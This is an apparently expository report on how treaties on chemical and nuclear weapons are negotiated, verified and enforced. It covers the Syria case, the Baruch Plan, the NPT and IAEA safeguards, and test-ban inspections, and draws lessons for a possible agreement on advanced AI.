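# Treaty Enforcement and Diplomacy for Dangerous Technologies, and Their Use for Advanced AI

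## How treaties are made, checked and enforced

A treaty is a written agreement between states under international law. Since the 1920s, governments have used treaties to restrict poison gas, germ weapons, nuclear weapons and other dangerous technologies. Many of these technologies are dual-use, meaning the same equipment or knowledge can serve both peaceful and dangerous purposes. Enriched uranium can fuel a power station or a bomb, and chlorine can purify drinking water or kill people. Some governments, researchers and campaigners now want an international agreement on advanced AI, which is also dual-use, and they look to the older treaties for models.

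No world police force enforces these treaties, so the states that make them must also monitor one another and decide how to respond to violations. Verification means gathering and judging evidence on whether parties are keeping a treaty. Enforcement is what the other parties do to a state that breaks the treaty, or threaten to do to prevent a breach.

The general rules on making and ending treaties come from the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), which has been in force since 1980. The *Convention prohibiting Chemical Weapons* (1993), usually called the Chemical Weapons Convention, illustrates how these rules apply. It has gone through nearly every stage a treaty can, including an official finding that Syria, a party to it, used the banned weapons.

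### From mandate to binding law

Negotiations start from a mandate, which sets what diplomats may negotiate and where. Agreeing on a mandate can take longer than the negotiation itself. Discussions of a complete chemical weapons ban began in 1961, but the formal mandate came only in 1983, according to a working paper of the Conference on Disarmament, the standing arms control forum in Geneva. During that time the main law was the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which prohibited the use of chemical weapons in war but left states free to develop and stockpile them, as the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA) notes.

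The choice of forum matters because each has its own members and voting rule. Under Article 9 of the Vienna Convention, every state that helped to draft a text must consent to its adoption. At an international conference, however, two-thirds of the states present and voting can adopt a text, unless the same majority chooses a different rule. The Conference on Disarmament works by consensus, so any participating state can block a decision. It adopted the chemical weapons text by consensus on 3 September 1992, but several negotiations later moved to other forums because a single state could block them.

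States began signing in Paris on 13 January 1993, and 130 had signed within two days, according to the Association for Diplomatic Studies and Training (ADST), an American oral history organisation. Signing an arms treaty usually creates only a duty to refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose, and a state can end that duty by making clear that it will not join. To become a party and take on the treaty's full obligations, a signatory must normally ratify it, usually after approval at home. In the United States, two-thirds of the senators voting must consent.

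A treaty also needs a condition for entering into force. If it has none, the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties requires every negotiating state to consent to be bound first, which would give each state a second chance to block the treaty. Drafters therefore tend to specify a number of ratifications. The closing articles of the Chemical Weapons Convention, which the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) reproduces, set entry into force at 180 days after the 65th ratification. The convention took effect on 29 April 1997 with 87 parties, 14 years after the formal mandate and 36 years after the first discussions.

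A state that wants to join a treaty but dislikes a particular clause can attach a reservation, a unilateral statement that excludes or changes the clause's legal effect for that state. The Vienna Convention allows this unless the treaty forbids it or the reservation is incompatible with the treaty's object and purpose. Other parties may object, but twelve months of silence normally counts as acceptance. Reservations badly weakened the Geneva Protocol. Many states kept the right to use gas in retaliation or against states outside the protocol, which reduced their commitment to little more than a promise not to use gas first. The 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention allows no reservations to its articles.

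A treaty creates no obligations for a state that has not consented to it, but its members can put states that stay out at a disadvantage. The Chemical Weapons Convention, for example, restricts the transfer of certain chemicals to non-members, which matters to any country with a chemical industry.

The last step is to put the treaty into national law, because treaties bind states but companies own most chemical plants. Article VII of the Chemical Weapons Convention obliges each party to make the banned activities a crime on its territory and for its nationals abroad, and to set up a national authority that deals with the inspectorate. Under Article 27 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state cannot use its internal law as an excuse for failing to perform a treaty.

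### Verification and the finding of a breach

Checking starts with the parties' own declarations. Within 30 days of joining the Chemical Weapons Convention, a state must declare the location, quantity and detailed inventory of any chemical weapons it holds. It must begin destroying them within two years and, under the original timetable, finish within ten years of the treaty's entry into force. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which the treaty created, visit the declared sites and watch the destruction.

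Parties can also check sites that a state has not declared. A party with suspicions can ask another for an explanation, which is due within ten days. It can also demand a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to any location on the other's territory. The inspected state gets as little as 12 hours' warning before the team reaches its border. It may shield secrets unrelated to the treaty, an arrangement known as managed access, but it may not refuse the visit. The OPCW's 41-member Executive Council can stop an inspection only if three-quarters of its members vote within 12 hours that the request is frivolous, abusive or outside the treaty. Under a consensus rule, a single member could block the inspection.

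Inspectors establish the facts, and governments then decide how to interpret them. The Executive Council needs the votes of two-thirds of all its members to make a substantive decision. In the Conference of the States Parties, which includes every member state, the chairman must first spend 24 hours seeking consensus. If that fails, two-thirds of those present and voting can decide.

Syria has been the hardest test of this system. It joined the treaty in 2013, under Western pressure over alleged gas attacks, and declared a stockpile. In April 2020 OPCW investigators concluded that there were reasonable grounds to believe its air force had dropped sarin, a nerve agent, on the town of Ltamenah on 24 and 30 March 2017, and chlorine on the hospital there on 25 March. That July the Council gave Syria 90 days to declare its remaining weapons and facilities. Syria declared nothing, and on 21 April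 2021 the Conference suspended its rights to vote, stand for the Council and hold office, as recorded in the OPCW's *Addressing the Possession and Use of Chemical Weapons* (2021). Eighty-seven states voted in favour and 15 against, including Russia, China and Syria itself. If the decision had required consensus, Syria could have blocked it. Quinn and Masterson (2021), in *States Censure Syria for Chemical Weapons Violations*, noted that the OPCW had never before suspended a member's rights.

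The response came four years after the attacks, and it was mild. The later record does not suggest that it changed the conduct of Bashar al-Assad's government. Assad fell in December 2024. In the OPCW's *Expedited On-Site Destruction of Any Remnants of Chemical Weapons* (2025), the Executive Council ordered faster destruction of any leftover weapons and credited Syria's "new political situation" after more than 11 years of obstruction. The 2021 decision had required Syria to complete every outstanding measure before it regained its rights. The Conference softened that condition in the OPCW's *Reinstatement of the Rights and Privileges of the Syrian Arab Republic* (2025), letting the Council decide in the light of "any progress made" and adding that this set no precedent. The Council restored the rights by consensus on 9 July 2026, according to Abdulghany's *The Restoration of Syria's Institutional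 Rights* (2026). Two months earlier, the OPCW had announced that dozens of undeclared chemical bombs and rockets had been found. Newsday (2026) reported that Assad's officials had declared 26 locations and that the OPCW had reason to believe there were about 100 more.

### Who can respond

Individual states have the widest choice of responses. The mildest is retorsion, an unfriendly but lawful act such as cutting diplomatic contacts, ending voluntary aid, or imposing an embargo that no agreement forbids. A state needs no legal justification for retorsion.

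A countermeasure goes further, because the injured state breaks one of its own obligations towards the wrongdoer, for example by freezing assets it has promised to protect. The earlier wrong excuses the breach. The International Law Commission (2001), in its commentary *Countermeasures*, set tight conditions. The measure must not involve force, must be proportionate and must be aimed only at the responsible state. It must seek compliance, not punishment, so it must end once the wrongdoer complies. The injured state must first demand that the wrong stop and must offer to negotiate. A state that takes countermeasures after misjudging the facts becomes a wrongdoer itself. These conditions come from the Commission's articles on state responsibility, which are not a treaty. The UN General Assembly only "took note" of the articles in December 2001 and commended them to governments, as Tams (2002)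 records, though the International Court of Justice had already relied on a draft in 1997.

Countermeasures are better suited to a dispute between two states than to a breach of a global ban. Syria's attacks hit people inside Syria, so no other state was clearly the injured party. Whether uninjured states may take countermeasures in the common interest is disputed, and the International Law Commission called the practice "embryonic".

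States can also suspend the treaty itself. Article 60 of the Vienna Convention allows this after a material breach, which is either a repudiation that the Convention does not permit or the violation of a provision essential to the treaty's purpose. In a two-party treaty, the other side may then suspend or terminate the treaty. In a treaty with many parties, the others can suspend or end it as a group only if they all agree. A specially affected party may suspend it only between itself and the offender. Any party may suspend its own performance if the breach "radically changes the position of every party", a rule that suits disarmament treaties, where each side's restraint depends on everyone else's. Suspension is still an awkward remedy, because a state that suspends a chemical weapons ban frees itself to make those weapons, which alarms its neighbours as much as the offender.

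The treaty's own organisation can also respond to a violation. Article XII of the Chemical Weapons Convention, *Measures to Redress a Situation and to Ensure Compliance, Including Sanctions*, allows the Conference to suspend a member's rights, recommend collective measures to the other parties and, in grave cases, refer the matter to the United Nations. The Conference cannot expel a member, because the treaty forbids depriving a party of membership. This rule makes some sense, since an expelled state would no longer have to admit inspectors. Organisations that provide benefits can also withdraw them, as the International Atomic Energy Agency can with technical assistance.

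Courts play a small part. The International Court of Justice in The Hague can hear a case only if the states involved have consented. They can consent for a single dispute, through a treaty clause or by a general declaration. The Vienna Convention lets one state take another to the Court without separate consent only in disputes about peremptory norms, the few rules from which no state may depart. It sends other disputes over breach and withdrawal to conciliation, which ends in a recommendation.

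Only the UN Security Council can order every state to act. Under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, it can impose sanctions or authorise force against a threat to peace, whether or not the target state has joined the treaty in question. A substantive decision needs nine of the fifteen votes and no veto from China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom or the United States. In practice, the Council therefore cannot act against those five or any state that one of them protects. In November 2017, for example, Russia vetoed the renewal of the mandate of a joint team from the UN and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which had blamed Syrian forces for several gas attacks. The OPCW's members, who have no vetoes, voted the next June to have the organisation's own staff identify the perpetrators. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran prevented a veto from blocking the return of sanctions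 through a "snapback" procedure, under which lifted sanctions return unless the Council votes to keep them lifted.

### Leaving a treaty

A party that no longer wants its obligations can often leave a treaty lawfully. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets a state withdraw on 90 days' notice if it decides that extraordinary events related to the treaty's subject have jeopardised its supreme interests. The state judges this for itself, but it must explain the events in writing to the other parties and to the UN Security Council, which gives the other parties time to dispute its reasons before it leaves.

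Under the Vienna Convention, a state may not withdraw from a treaty that has no withdrawal clause unless the parties intended to allow withdrawal or the nature of the treaty implies a right to withdraw. A state that withdraws under either exception must give at least twelve months' notice.

A government might also argue that circumstances have fundamentally changed. Article 62 accepts this argument only if the parties did not foresee the change, the old circumstances were an essential basis of their consent, and the change radically transforms what they still have to do. A state cannot rely on a change that its own breach caused. The requirement that the change be unforeseen is hard to meet for treaties on fast-moving technology, because negotiators who expect rapid progress cannot easily claim later that they did not foresee it. They therefore have to build ways of adjusting into the treaty,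 as the drafters of the chemical convention did with a scientific advisory board and review conferences, normally held every five years.

### Treaties and political declarations

Governments often choose to make political declarations, which record what they intend without creating legal duties. Whether a document is a treaty or a declaration depends on the parties' intention rather than its title, because the Vienna definition of a treaty covers any written agreement between states that international law governs, "whatever its particular designation". That intention usually shows in the procedural clauses. The chemical convention has clauses on ratification and entry into force, and requires registration with the United Nations under Article 102 of the Charter. The 35 states that signed the Helsinki Final Act, a political settlement between the Cold War blocs in 1975, wrote into it that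 it was not eligible for that registration.

Unlike breaking a treaty, breaking a political declaration is not a wrongful act in international law, so other states cannot use it to justify countermeasures, and they have no treaty to suspend. They can only complain or resort to retorsion. But declarations are faster to make because they need no ratification. Ministers can agree one at a single meeting and revise it at the next. This makes declarations useful for naming a shared worry, starting a series of meetings or trying out wording that might later go into a treaty. A treaty is worth the extra time when inspectors need a legal right to enter, when national criminal law has to reach private companies, or when a state will give up something valuable only if its rivals are legally bound to do the same.

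### When does the threat of a response deter?

Legal force does not by itself make anyone comply, as Syria showed. In 1960 the strategist Fred Iklé, then at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, argued that the risk of detection deters a violator only if he fears consequences that outweigh his gains. That was the thesis of Iklé's *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (1960), and he developed it the following January in an article called "After Detection—What?" A simple formula captures the idea. Cheating is deterred when

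p × q × L > G

where p is the chance of detection, q the chance that a response follows detection, L the loss that the response inflicts, and G the gain from cheating.

Suppose that p is 0.6, L is 200 and G is 100. If a response is certain (q = 1), the expected loss is 0.6 × 1 × 200 = 120, which exceeds the gain, so a calculating government keeps the treaty. If a response follows only half the time (q = 0.5), the expected loss drops to 60 and the government gains by cheating. Better inspection alone would not deter it, because even certain detection (p = 1) would raise the expected loss only to 100, which equals the gain. With p at 0.6, the chance of a response must exceed about 83 per cent for the expected loss to outweigh the gain.

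The size of L depends on the kind of response. Iklé separated "restorative" measures, which return the injured side to the military position it would have held without the treaty, from punitive measures, which go further. Roberts (2001), in *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question*, quotes his description of restoration from the cheat's point of view: "heads you lose, tails we're even". If a response merely cancels the gain, L equals G, so p × q × L stays below G unless detection and response are both certain. Punishment has to set the violator back by more than it gained, but it also hurts the punisher. Iklé expected injured states to hesitate because they valued other policies more than answering "an accomplished evasion". Making L larger can therefore make q smaller. Roberts adds that when cheating threatens only a few of a treaty's many parties, there may be no coalition willing to act.

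The formula applies to a government looking for a chance to cheat, but many states comply because the treaty suits them. It also omits reputation, which can suffer when cheating is detected even if nobody formally responds. In the example with q at 0.5, a loss of reputation worth more than 67 would restore deterrence.

It also assumes that the inspectors are never wrong. If honest states face a 10 per cent chance of being falsely accused and given the same penalty, honesty also carries an expected penalty. Cheating then adds only 0.5 to the chance of punishment, so the added expected penalty in the first example falls from 120 to 100, which no longer deters cheating. Fear of error also lowers q, because allies want proof. Roberts recalls the Reagan administration's "Yellow Rain" allegations that the Soviet Union and its proxies had used chemical and biological weapons in Afghanistan and Southeast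 Asia. The allegations failed to convince many American allies and damaged trust in later American evidence.

The formula also leaves out how long a penalty takes to arrive. A penalty that arrives next week counts the same as one that arrives in four years, as Syria's did. The later penalty may hardly matter to a violator who needs only a few months to win a war or build a bomb.

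## Nuclear material under inspection, 1946 to 1997

A nuclear bomb needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and obtaining either is the hardest step in building one. Baker (2023) points out in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* that both are also fairly rare and give off radiation, which makes them easier to track than most dangerous goods. Governments that wanted to stop the spread of the bomb therefore concentrated on the material. They first tried to put it under international ownership. When that failed, they left it in national hands and sent inspectors to count it.

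### The Baruch Plan

In January 1946 the UN General Assembly set up a commission to find ways to confine atomic energy to peaceful uses. The United States was then the only country with the bomb. Its delegate, the financier Bernard Baruch, presented the American proposal on 14 June. His speech, *The Baruch Plan* (1946), called for an International Atomic Development Authority that would own or manage every nuclear activity dangerous to world security. The Authority would take control of the world's uranium and thorium, run the plants that made bomb material and own what they produced. Only the Authority could do research on atomic explosives. Nations and their citizens could operate research reactors and make radioactive tracers only with its licence.

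Baruch expected the Authority's ownership of plants to make inspection easier. If the Authority alone could lawfully run enrichment plants, any other enrichment plant would be a violation, whatever its stated purpose, and inspectors would only have to find it. Where national plants are legal, inspectors also have to determine whether they are being used for prohibited purposes.

The idea of international ownership came from a report that Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal had overseen for the US government earlier that year. Baruch added automatic punishment, which went much further than their recommendations, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2005). He wanted penalties that were fixed in advance and that no country could veto, for offences such as possessing a bomb or seizing one of the Authority's plants. A government that seized a plant might build a bomb within 12 months, or sooner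 if it had prepared in secret, and Baruch thought this left too little time for a long debate in the Security Council.

The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had only once the controls and punishments were in place. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, President Harry Truman refused to give up American weapons without a guarantee that the Soviet Union could not build its own. The Soviet Union replied on 19 June with a proposal to ban the weapons first, destroy all stocks within three months and work out the controls afterwards.

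Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, told the UN Security Council's *106th meeting* (1947) that the American plan would secure a monopoly for one country and postpone the ban indefinitely. He argued that removing the veto meant assuming from the start that the great powers would be the violators. He agreed that violators should be punished and that an inspectorate might make some of its own decisions by majority vote, but he insisted that sanctions go through the Security Council, where the Soviet Union could block them.

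Soviet archives suggest that better drafting would not have closed the gap. Stalin launched a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, ten months before Baruch presented his plan. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* reports that a scientific adviser warned in October 1946 that the Soviet delegation appeared to oppose verification altogether, and that Stalin approved adding inspection to the Soviet proposal the next month. Forty years later Gromyko said he was certain that Stalin would not have given up his own bomb, and that Stalin knew Truman would not give up his. A recollection that late is weak evidence by itself, but Stalin's order of August 1945 supports it.

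Other delegates also criticized the veto clause, privately calling it "unrealistic", according to Time's *Faces to the Sun*. The clause could not have done what Baruch wanted, because punishing a great power risked war with it under any voting rule.

The commission approved the plan on 30 December 1946 by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining (Kihss, 1946, *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0*). The plan still had to pass the Security Council, where Moscow had a veto, and by early 1947 it had failed. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949. In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Hatz (2025) reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. One lesson Hatz reports from them is that rivals will not see a proposal as fair if it locks in one nation's technological lead.

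### An inspectorate and a bargain

After the UN General Assembly endorsed the majority plan in 1948, a speaker in an Assembly debate warned that if individual countries owned the nuclear plants, inspection would be no "stronger than the good faith and intentions" of those countries. Governments eventually chose national ownership with inspection, the weaker arrangement, because it was the one they could agree on.

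President Dwight Eisenhower proposed an international atomic agency in 1953, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) began work in Vienna in 1957. Its founding treaty, the IAEA Statute, requires it to spread peaceful nuclear technology and ensure that the agency's help serves no military purpose. The Statute also lets members deposit nuclear material with the agency for others to use, an arrangement that slightly resembles Baruch's Authority, but in practice suppliers preferred to deal directly with their customers. The agency must respect "the sovereign rights of States", and membership alone does not oblige a country to accept inspectors. At first the agency applied safeguards (its system of accounting, seals, cameras and inspections) only to projects it had assisted and to activities that governments had asked it to check.

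The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) made inspection a general duty. It opened for signature in July 1968 and entered into force in March 1970. Under the text in UNODA's *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, states without nuclear weapons promise never to acquire them and to accept IAEA safeguards on all their peaceful nuclear material. In return, they keep an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy and may take part in the fullest possible exchange of equipment and knowledge. All parties, including those with nuclear weapons, promise to negotiate in good faith towards nuclear disarmament.

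The treaty divides states into nuclear-weapon states and all others. The nuclear-weapon states are those that exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967: the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), the United Kingdom, France and China. They may keep their weapons for the time being and have no duty to accept safeguards. They have volunteered some civilian sites for inspection but can withdraw material from those sites under the terms of their offers. No later nuclear power can join on the same terms. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, and the IAEA checks only particular facilities and materials there, as Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* describes.

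The NPT avoided the problem that defeated the Baruch Plan because it did not require either superpower to give up its arsenal first. By the 1960s each could destroy the other, and both benefited if no other state got the bomb. In Hatz's account, Boudreaux and colleagues argue that the treaty became possible only once the superpowers were vulnerable to each other in this way. The states without nuclear weapons gained some assurance that their neighbours would not acquire them, but they had to agree not to acquire their own in return for a promise of disarmament negotiations with no deadline.

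States without nuclear weapons had the most leverage in 1995, when the Non-Proliferation Treaty's initial 25-year term ended and a majority of the parties could extend it for a fixed period or indefinitely. The parties extended it indefinitely, so it could no longer lapse if the nuclear powers failed to disarm. They still hold review conferences, normally every five years, but these cannot compel any state to disarm.

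Article X of the NPT lets a party leave on three months' notice. As under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the party must cite its "supreme interests" and explain its decision. This is a weakness because a state can build enrichment plants lawfully, with foreign help, and then withdraw with the plants intact. North Korea, which announced its withdrawal in January 2003, is the only state to have tried to leave.

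### How inspectors check a nuclear plant

The NPT requires states without nuclear weapons to accept a comprehensive safeguards agreement, under which a government first declares its nuclear material and the design of the plants that hold it. It reports a new plant before any material arrives. Inspectors then compare the building with the drawings, because an undeclared pipe or door could be used to remove material. They also choose "strategic points", the places where measurements and cameras will provide the most information.

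The operator divides the plant into material balance areas and records everything that enters or leaves each one. This works much like stocktaking in a shop. The books show how much material should be there, and the operator periodically stops to measure how much there is. The difference is the "material unaccounted for", or MUF:

MUF = (opening stock + additions − removals) − closing stock

Suppose a plant begins the year with 500 kg of plutonium, receives 8,000 kg and ships out 7,900 kg. The books show 600 kg. If the operator measures 590 kg, the material unaccounted for (MUF) is 10 kg. The cause could be theft, plutonium stuck in the pipes or a slightly inaccurate scale. Inspectors therefore compare the MUF with the error they would expect from honest measurement.

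They also need to know how much missing material would matter. A significant quantity is the approximate amount from which a country might be able to make one nuclear explosive, allowing for losses in manufacture. A smaller amount could explode, and the bomb dropped on Nagasaki contained only about 6 kg of plutonium. The quantities and conversion times below come from the IAEA's 2022 safeguards glossary. The timeliness goals, which are target times for detecting a sudden removal, come from its 2001 glossary.

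| Material | Significant quantity | Time to turn it into bomb components | Timeliness goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium, separated from used fuel | 8 kg | 7 to 10 days as metal; 1 to 3 weeks in most other forms | 1 month |
| Highly enriched uranium (20% or more uranium-235), unused | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7 to 10 days as metal; 1 to 3 weeks in most other forms | 1 month |
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium in used reactor fuel | 8 kg or 25 kg, as above | 1 to 3 months | 3 months |
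| Uranium with less than 20% uranium-235 | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3 to 12 months | 1 year |

The conversion times in the table assume that the country has already built and tested everything else the bomb needs. A government that had done so could turn separated plutonium into bomb components within three weeks, but the inspectors' goal is to detect a diversion within a month. The IAEA applies these detection goals to states where it has not ruled out secret nuclear activity, and it can accept slower detection elsewhere.

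Between visits, inspectors rely on containment and surveillance. After measuring the contents of a container, they close it with a seal that shows whether anyone has opened it. Some seals carry unique markings, while others send a signal through a fibre-optic loop and record each opening. Cameras watch the surrounding area. If the seal is intact at the next visit and the cameras show nothing unusual, the inspectors do not need to measure the contents again. If the seal is broken, they must remeasure, although the break does not prove theft because a worker may have damaged the seal by accident.

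During inspections, inspectors count items, weigh containers and measure the radiation from a sample of them. They send small samples of material to laboratories, including the IAEA's own at Seibersdorf in Austria, for chemical analysis. Used fuel under water gives off a blue glow, which inspectors can check from above the pool to tell real fuel from dummies. The IAEA's list of concealment methods includes using dummies and borrowing material from a second plant during a visit. To detect borrowing, inspectors coordinate some checks across a whole country.

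### Why a large plant cannot account for every bomb's worth

Accounting works well for fuel rods, which inspectors can count. It works less well at a reprocessing plant, which dissolves used fuel in acid to extract plutonium, because the operator has to estimate how much material is in the tanks and pipes. The IAEA expects an uncertainty of 1 per cent in the material balance at such a plant, compared with 0.2 per cent at a uranium enrichment plant.

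For a plant that handles 8 tonnes of plutonium a year, the 1 per cent standard deviation is 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. Even if nobody takes anything, the MUF will exceed 80 kg in one direction or the other in about one year out of three, so the plant cannot account for ten bombs' worth of plutonium from the yearly figures alone.

The IAEA's 2001 glossary sets the false alarm rate for the usual statistical test at 5 per cent or less, so inspectors must ignore any apparent loss below about 132 kg (1.645 × 80). If someone removes 8 kg, the chance of an alarm rises only from 5 per cent to about 6. For a 90 per cent chance of an alarm, they would have to take about 234 kg, or 29 significant quantities. To detect a loss of 8 kg with the same probability, the operator would need measurements nearly 30 times as precise.

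More frequent stocktaking helps inspectors detect smaller losses. If the plant took stock each month with the same 1 per cent error, the monthly uncertainty would be about 6.7 kg, and inspectors would have a 90 per cent chance of noticing a loss of about 20 kg. But an operator who removed 0.7 kg a month would still have enough for a bomb within a year, and the loss would be too small to detect in any single month's figures.

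Inspectors at large plants therefore depend heavily on evidence other than the accounts. Cameras and radiation detectors can show whether plutonium has left by an unapproved route, even when the accounts cannot show that it is missing. Design checks limit the number of possible routes. A government that wants to divert material has to defeat several of these measures at once without knowing which containers the inspectors will sample. This makes diversion riskier than the accounting figures suggest, although nobody can reliably express the combined risk as a single number.

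### The finding of non-compliance

When records, measurements or seals do not match, inspectors first look for an innocent explanation. If they cannot find one, they may escalate the case under Article XII.C of the agency's Statute, in a sequence described in *Exposing Nuclear Non-compliance*. The inspectors report non-compliance to the director general, who passes the report to the Board of Governors, made up of 35 member states. If the Board agrees that a breach has occurred, it calls on the state to correct it and reports the matter to all the agency's members, the Security Council and the General Assembly.

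Under a comprehensive agreement, diversion includes removing material "for purposes unknown", so inspectors do not have to prove that a government was building a bomb. The Board can also act when the agency cannot verify that no diversion has taken place. These rules matter because a government can usually hide its purpose by denying access.

The Board needs only a simple majority to make the finding, and no member has a veto. In September 2026 it voted 23 to 3 to report Iran to the Security Council despite Russian and Chinese opposition, according to The Express Tribune (2026). The agency itself can only cut off technical assistance, ask for the return of materials it has supplied and suspend a state's membership rights. Stronger penalties are up to the Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto them, and this veto is what Baruch and Gromyko disagreed about.

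By 2022, the agency had found six cases of non-compliance under this procedure, according to the Vienna research centre VCDNP (2022). The first was Iraq.

### Iraq's secret programme

Iraq joined the NPT in 1969, and IAEA inspectors regularly visited the reactors and fuel stores it declared at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad. They found the declared material where it should have been. After the Gulf War of 1991, the Security Council ordered the defeated Iraq to disclose and give up its nuclear weapons program, and gave inspectors far wider access than safeguards allowed.

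They discovered a large secret effort to enrich uranium, much of it with electromagnetic separators, which use powerful magnets to separate the uranium-235 that a bomb needs from the heavier uranium-238. Some of this work took place at Tuwaitha itself, in buildings that inspectors had no reason to enter under the routine rules. In July 1991 the Board found Iraq in breach of its safeguards agreement.

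Iraq had also planned to exploit the gap between inspections. After invading Kuwait in August 1990, it started a crash project to extract highly enriched uranium from its declared reactor fuel and make a single bomb. Inspectors visited only about twice a year, and the conversion times in the table run from weeks to a few months. Allied bombing in January 1991 halted the project.

The IAEA's mandate had always covered all of a state's peaceful nuclear material, declared or not, but the agency concentrated on the sites that governments told it about. Under the NPT, it had to avoid hampering economic development, and the standard agreement limited routine inspections to agreed strategic points. The agency could ask for a special inspection elsewhere, but it had never used this power to look for a secret plant and had little information of its own about where to look.

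The chance of detection, which matters in Iklé's argument about deterrence, was fairly high for fuel in a declared store and close to zero for a secret factory. So a government that wanted a bomb had good reason to build the factory. Baker notes that the system repeatedly failed to detect undeclared facilities. But outsiders discovered the associated weapons programmes, or governments abandoned them, before any produced a bomb. Iraq came so close that other governments decided to change the rules.

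### The Additional Protocol

In 1993 the IAEA started Programme 93+2, a reform effort named for its starting year and its planned length of two years. Its aim was to check whether states' declarations were complete as well as correct. The agency could make some of the changes under its existing powers. For example, inspectors could take environmental samples at places they were already entitled to visit. They wipe surfaces with cloths and send the dust to a laboratory, where analysts can measure the mix of uranium isotopes in tiny particles. If a plant's operator claims to make only reactor fuel but the dust contains highly enriched uranium, the operator needs to explain where it came from.

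Other changes needed new legal rights, so in May 1997 the Board approved a model Additional Protocol, which each state can add to its safeguards agreement. Besides its main nuclear plants, a state that accepts the protocol must declare uranium mines, other buildings at nuclear sites, the manufacture of key equipment such as centrifuge parts, fuel-cycle research that involves no nuclear material, and plans for the next ten years. To hide a programme, the state must now keep it consistent with a long list of declared facts about its industry, each of which the agency can compare with satellite images, trade records and tips from national intelligence services.

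The protocol also introduced complementary access, which lets inspectors follow up questions outside the usual strategic points. They normally give 24 hours' notice, or two hours for another building on a nuclear site they are already visiting. The state can use managed access to protect commercial secrets. Inspectors may also ask to take environmental samples at a place the state has not declared. If the state cannot let them in, it must try to satisfy them at a neighbouring location or by other means. This right is weaker than a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which a state may not refuse.

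If the IAEA finds no sign of diversion or secret activity after a full review, it can draw a "broader conclusion" that all of a country's nuclear material remains in peaceful use. It first did so in 1999. A country that receives this conclusion may get fewer routine inspections, which is one practical reason to accept the protocol. By the end of 2022, the agency was applying this lighter system in 69 countries, according to Hiroshima for Peace's *Hiroshima Report 2024(2) IAEA Safeguards Applied to the NPT NNWS* (2024).

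The protocol is voluntary because it gives the IAEA rights that states had not granted when they joined the NPT. The treaty requires them to conclude a safeguards agreement, and most had already done so on the old terms. Amending the treaty would have been almost impossible, because a majority of all parties must approve, including every nuclear-weapon state and every party on the IAEA Board at the time. Even then, an amendment binds only the states that ratify it.

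Some governments also saw the Additional Protocol as extending an unequal bargain. Brazil's 2008 national defence strategy ruled out new restrictions under the NPT until the nuclear powers had made progress on disarmament. The nuclear powers have their own protocols, but these do not put their weapons programmes under inspection.

Around 2021, 136 states had Additional Protocols in force, more than two-thirds of those with safeguards agreements, according to the IAEA. Baker found no known major failure of comprehensive safeguards combined with an Additional Protocol. This record is encouraging, but it partly reflects which states chose to sign. A government planning a secret plant has the most reason to avoid the protocol, and it can decline to sign or stop applying it, as Iran did in 2021.

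## Arms limits between Washington and Moscow, 1958 to 2026

The United States and the Soviet Union limited their nuclear arsenals through agreements with each other. IAEA safeguards did not cover these arsenals, so each country had to check the other's compliance itself.

### Three inspections or seven

In October 1958 the United States, the Soviet Union and the United Kingdom opened talks in Geneva on banning nuclear tests. Other countries can detect a test in the air, in space or under the sea from far away. An underground test may produce little except a tremor, and earthquakes cause tremors too. An explosion pushes the ground outward in every direction, so every seismometer should record a push first. In an earthquake, one mass of rock slides past another, so some seismometers record a push first and others a pull. If the tremor is weak, background noise can hide that first movement.

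American underground tests in late 1958 produced weaker signals than experts had assumed, so more earthquakes could be mistaken for a bomb of a given size. A government could also muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large cavity. Somebody had to visit the site to settle the doubtful cases. Washington had earlier wanted 20 on-site inspections a year. In early 1963 it was asking for seven, and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was offering three, as Daley (2026) recounts in *Proving the Negative*.

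Seismology could not settle how many inspections a year were needed. Suppose 50 tremors a year remained unexplained and one of them was a secret test. Three random inspections would have a 6 per cent chance of reaching the right site, and seven would have a 14 per cent chance. With one secret test a year for five years, the chance of catching at least one would be 27 per cent with three inspections a year and 53 per cent with seven. Real inspectors would do better because they would go to the most suspicious sites, but the arithmetic still does not show that seven is enough or three too few. Daley describes each figure as a political judgement about how much uncertainty a government should accept. President John F. Kennedy needed the Senate's consent, and Khrushchev had to answer to colleagues who regarded inspectors as spies. The two sides also disagreed about inspection procedures, so compromising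 on five might not have produced a treaty.

Washington and Moscow settled for limits they could check from outside each other's territory. The treaty they signed with Britain in August 1963 banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground. It greatly reduced radioactive fallout, but both superpowers went on developing weapons through underground tests for more than 25 years. A 1996 treaty would ban all nuclear tests and allow on-site inspections. About 300 sensor stations now support it, according to Baker, but it cannot enter into force until 44 named states ratify it, and several have not.

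### Why inspection can make a bargain impossible

The Soviet fear of spying was an example of a wider problem. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that states refuse inspections because inspectors looking for banned weapons also learn other things, such as where a base is vulnerable or how few shells are in the depot. They use this to explain why arms agreements are rare, even though two rivals could often reach the same balance of power more cheaply by agreement than through an arms race. The usual explanation is fear of cheating, but Coe and Vaynman object that a state could remove that fear by opening its territory to inspectors.

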